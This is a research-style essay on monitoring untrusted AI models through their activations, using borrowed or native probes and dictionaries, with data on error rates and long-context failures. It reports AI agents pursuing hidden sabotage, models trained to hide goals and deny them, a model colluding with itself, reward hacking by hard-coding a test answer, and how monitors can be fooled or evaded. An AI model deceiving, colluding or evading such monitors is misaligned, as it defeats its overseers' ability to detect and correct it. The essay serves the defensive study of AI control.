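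Steering isn't strictly necessary for an alarm either, since a feature that merely accompanies misbehaviour is enough as long as it continues to do so. But the two could separate in deployment, as gender and profession did for the professor and nurse classifier. A feature the misbehaviour depends on is safer to watch, because the misbehaviour is less likely to occur without it.

A team could check for this dependence without an upward map. It would use the borrowed feature only to sort texts by whether they activate it, then average the untrusted model's activations over each group. The difference between the averages is a steering vector in the untrusted model's space. If subtracting this vector reduces the misbehaviour, and subtracting one computed the same way from randomly sorted texts does not, the feature is connected to something the model uses. If the misbehaviour doesn't change,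 the model may still have another way to produce it. The test also requires situations in which the untrusted model misbehaves, and a team may have none for the kinds of misbehaviour it fears most.

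## How well would this serve as a monitor?

The Universal Activation Bus's shared probes come closest to testing the whole proposal, because a probe that reads translated activations does most of what a monitor would do. They scored very well, but most of the properties tested were easy to detect.

### Nine properties, one probe each

For each property, Kim and colleagues ran 100 texts with it and 100 without it through the Bus's four original models, then trained one probe on the resulting 800 activations in the common space. On 200 new texts per model, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo-2-7B, which supplied no training examples. Probes trained separately on each original model's own activations averaged 0.963, so sharing a probe between the four models did not lower the average AUROC.

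| Property | What the probe had to tell apart | Original models | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | School maths problems and exam questions without maths | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sycophancy | "Are you sure?" conversations and ordinary ones | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Toxicity | Toxic comments and news articles | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 |
| Science | Hard science questions and non-science exam questions | 0.987–0.999 | 0.995 |
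| Factual | Exam questions and opinion-survey questions | 0.991–1.000 | 0.981 |
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.943–0.964 | 0.970 |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative film reviews | 0.856–0.959 | 0.968 |
| Emotion | Angry and joyful messages | 0.807–0.888 | 0.863 |
| Bias | Questions whose answer the text leaves open and ones it settles | 0.956–0.988 | 0.853 |

In the first five comparisons, the two sides come from different datasets or different parts of one dataset, so wording or format alone could probably separate the texts. The other four take both sides from the same source, and their scores are mostly lower. The bias probe's score also fell by at least 0.1 when the probe was moved to OLMo, which the average doesn't show.

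All nine are properties of the text, so a trusted model could identify them by reading it. The sycophancy probe, for example, seems to detect that a user has questioned an answer, not that the model is giving in to please the user.

AUROC is also a poor guide to how a monitor performs when false alarms have to be rare. Suppose the scores for texts with and without the property follow bell curves of equal width, and a team sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of harmless texts raise a flag. The monitor would then catch about 63 per cent of the bad cases at an AUROC of 0.970, OLMo's score for refusal, and about 20 per cent at 0.853, its score for bias. Catching 90 per cent would take an AUROC of about 0.995. Kim and colleagues tested only 100 texts without each property, too few to show whether the probes are that good at strict thresholds. Even a probe with no false alarms on 100 texts could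 have an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 3 per cent.

### One bad case in ten thousand

Suppose one input in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these cases while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless inputs. A million inputs contain 100 bad cases and 999,900 harmless ones, so the monitor raises 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless inputs.

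These error rates are realistic for a good monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe selected for further study missed 8.6 per cent of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7 per cent of short ordinary prompts. At one attack in 10,000 prompts, that would give 91 correct flags and about 7,000 false ones per million. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

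The usual remedy is a second check. If a language model reads only the flagged inputs, and it also catches 90 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, it would reduce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones to 81 and about 100. That would be manageable, but the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both might wrongly flag harmless text such as a spy novel.

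Kramár and colleagues tested this kind of combination. Their probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

A dictionary makes the base-rate problem worse because each feature on a monitor's watch list can raise a false alarm. If 20 features each wrongly flag 1 per cent of inputs independently, the list wrongly flags about 18 per cent. False alarms also accumulate over the steps of an agent's task. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per step, again assuming independence, about 40 per cent of harmless 50-step tasks raise at least one flag. A team therefore has to set thresholds based on the false-alarm rate of the whole watch list over a whole task.

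### Has anyone tested this on deception or sabotage?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a borrowed dictionary can catch a model that is deceiving someone, sabotaging a task or pursuing another hidden aim. The audit that found hidden objectives in a residual channel comes close, but it described whole models rather than flagging individual inputs.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a probe for lies on one model's honest and false answers to 24 factual questions, then applied it to a model from another family. Instead of a dictionary, it used relative representations with 48 neutral prompts as anchors. The average AUROC across six ordered pairs of small models was 0.933, and it fell to 0.821 when the setting of the lies also changed, for example from a role-play to a bluffing game.

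The prompts told the models to lie, however, so a reader of the text could have caught every case. The lying prompts were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, which means the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Padding affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so it is unclear whether length explains the original result or the padding broke the test. Adding the lie direction to an honest model produced incoherent, story-like text rather than plausible lies, which suggests that the direction partly represents fiction.

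#### Probes trained on the monitored model

Much stronger tests exist for probes trained directly on the model they monitor. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts for *Telling FIBS*, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the text or a well-known fact. They trained probes on large models' activations as the models processed these transcripts, then tested the probes on agents told to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each step, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

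On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. But at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, one of the probes on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open model. The earlier finding that a model's original computation adds little AUROC over a replay might therefore understate what activations add at strict thresholds.

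The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the agent's reasoning and system prompt could affect its activations but were hidden from the text monitors. However, steps before the agent began the side task counted as harmless, so a probe that only detected the secret instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that can't be detected from the text alone, using eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. When asked about a particular goal, a version that has it will lie in the same words that another version uses to answer truthfully. The probes separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997 for five versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying that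 it lied, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probes' 0.908.

A borrowed dictionary might fail to distinguish false denials from true ones. A denial reads the same whether or not it is a lie, so fitting the map to the trusted model's activations does not require the map to preserve the difference. These models would make a good end-to-end test, since the weights of seven of them are public. A team could map their activations to those of a small Qwen model and check whether any feature separates the false denials from the true ones.

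Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each of the two families where they tested several sizes. This is discouraging for the proposal, because large models seem to represent their own falsehoods more clearly, and translating their activations into a small model's space may lose that clarity.

### Text unlike the calibration text

A monitor is most useful on inputs that are rare, strange or from long agent tasks, but the team usually fits the map on ordinary web text. Kim and colleagues' probe results are fairly encouraging, because they did not train the Bus on the probes' texts, although the school maths problems in both sets came from the same dataset. But the probes' texts were short and of familiar kinds, and the probes were trained and tested on text from the same sources.

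Kramár and colleagues show that a lot can go wrong with probes even without a map. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests hidden among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
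| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over all tokens fails because a 100-token request hardly changes an average over 900,000 tokens. Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. The same is true of a watch-list rule that raises a flag when a feature passes its threshold anywhere in the text. A team that set its thresholds on short passages could expect many false alarms on long tasks.

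Kramár and colleagues solved most of the problem either by averaging over short windows or by training on long prompts, though the long prompts took 22 times the computing resources to train on. A monitor with a borrowed dictionary could use windows too. But unfamiliar text can cause errors in more places, because the team's map and other people's SAE and labels may all be based on text that looks nothing like an agent's work. Before relying on any threshold, a team would need to run the whole monitor on long, harmless transcripts from the untrusted model's job.

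### Do dictionary features beat plain probes?

Even a model's own SAE features rarely improve on a plain probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose whichever of several ordinary probing methods did best on validation data, then chose again with SAE probes among the options. The second time, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

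Using SAE features made no meaningful difference on average when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. The features were expected to help more in these cases because a dictionary already picks out meaningful directions. On eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, for example because it was in another language, the SAE probes often did worse than plain ones.

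*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for deception. On Gemma 2 27B, SAE features did not clearly improve on whole activations, except in one setting involving pressure and harm. There, they seemed to help separate deception from other safety-related signals.

This is likely because a plain probe can use any direction in the activation, including those the SAE fails to reconstruct. A single feature may also be too simple to capture deception. On Kimi K3, Hollinsworth and colleagues' linear probes had an AUROC of 0.89, while more complex probes that read many tokens and layers reached 0.98. A borrowed dictionary would have the same limits and add translation errors, so it would probably do worse than a native SAE.

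But all these comparisons use labelled examples, so they leave out properties that nobody thought to label, where a dictionary is more useful. A dictionary's labels also let people inspect a detector. In a task of detecting the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank an SAE probe's eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, raised AUROC on the shifted test by 0.024.

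### Cost, coverage and trust

The main alternatives are to train a probe or an SAE on the untrusted model itself, or to have a trusted model read its text.

| Monitor | Work for each new model | Coverage | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed dictionary | Fit a map on paired activations | Concepts that the trusted model has and the map preserves | The dictionary, its labels and the map |
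| Native probe | Run labelled examples and train a small classifier | Properties that somebody has labelled | That the examples resemble real cases |
| Native SAE | Train a large dictionary and label it | Concepts the SAE learned, including ones the trusted model lacks | The labels and whoever wrote them |
| Trusted model reading text | Almost none | Whatever the text reveals and the reader understands | The reader's intentions and ability |

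A borrowed dictionary takes more compute to run than a native probe. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe needs about 4,000 multiplications, while a borrowed encoder with 16,384 features needs about 67 million. A team that watches only 100 features, each with its own threshold, can reduce that to about 400,000. A trusted model with 2 billion parameters needs roughly 2 billion multiplications per token to read the text, which is still modest next to the 17 billion parameters that Qwen3.5-397B uses for each token. Text monitoring takes a lot of compute mainly when the model reading the text has to be large. Kramár and colleagues' probes needed less than one ten-thousandth as much compute to run as the language models they matched.

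The borrowed dictionary also saves less preparation than it seems to. The labels in Hollinsworth and colleagues' collection depend on the transcripts, not on the model, so anyone can avoid most of the labelling without a map by running the same transcripts through a new model and training a fresh probe. The borrowed dictionary does save work compared with training a native SAE, but Chen and colleagues found that for small dictionaries, fitting the map could take more compute than it saved in SAE training.

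The borrowed dictionary has a clearer advantage in trustworthiness over a model that reads text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind *Telling FIBS*, describes a model that its researchers trained to collude with itself. The model judged dangerous answers accurately in nearly every case, but called its own answers about biological weapons safe. Using a weak model as the reader avoids collusion, but a stronger model may persuade it to accept bad answers. In another FAR.AI example, a model wrote code that just returned the expected answer to the single test, then defended this as good practice. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the code, although its instructions warned it about this trick.

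A probe or dictionary has no goals and can't be persuaded by an argument. But because it is built only from its training examples, it handles unfamiliar cases less well than a language model, which can draw on broad knowledge. A model trained against any of these monitors may also learn to evade it.

### What laboratories used in 2026

The laboratories' documents describe a mixture of text and activation monitoring. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google uses to detect cyber misuse of Gemini. Those probes target harmful requests from users, not misbehaviour by the model. The safeguards for internal use in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include automated monitoring after the fact and classifiers that block actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of reviewing both the actions and the written reasoning of its internal coding agents.

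Interest in reading activations is growing because written reasoning may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team now treats monitoring from activations as more urgent. The post reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

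So far, much of this work takes place in audits before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where it believed it was being tested but did not say so. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored what the tools showed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation that 43 per cent of transcripts showed internal signs that the model was aware of being tested, and that these signs were linked to a choice it made, but cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Outside the large laboratories, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that the company built to catch models in real time when they cheat on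 their tasks.

Each activation tool whose construction these accounts explain was built for the model it reads. That makes sense for a laboratory, which has full access to its own models and enough compute to train tools for them.

### Where a borrowed dictionary would still help

The method is probably most useful for a first look at a new model. An outside evaluator may have only a few days of access and no labelled examples of what might be wrong. If the model passes the compatibility screen, a few hundred documents are enough to fit a rough map. The evaluator could then compare groups of inputs, such as tasks that look like tests and those that look like real work, and list the features whose average strength differs most. Averaging over many inputs reduces the noise that makes single flags unreliable. Each suspicious difference would suggest a native probe to train, which could then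 do the monitoring.

The borrowed dictionary could also serve as a check on native tools, particularly when their labels or descriptions come from a copy of the untrusted model. If the native description of an activation covers only routine file management, but a "concealment" feature is strongly active in the borrowed dictionary, somebody should look at that case. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both tools could miss the same thing. Translation errors will produce many disagreements on harmless text, so a team would first have to measure how often the tools normally disagree, then investigate only the kinds of input where they disagree unusually often.

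The case for using this method as a monitor is strongest when the untrusted model is a fine-tuned copy of a model that people have already examined. The dictionary then often works without a map, and a team could run it on every saved version during training to see which features become more or less active. A sudden change in a feature's activity would be a reason to look more closely, even if the feature's old label no longer fits.
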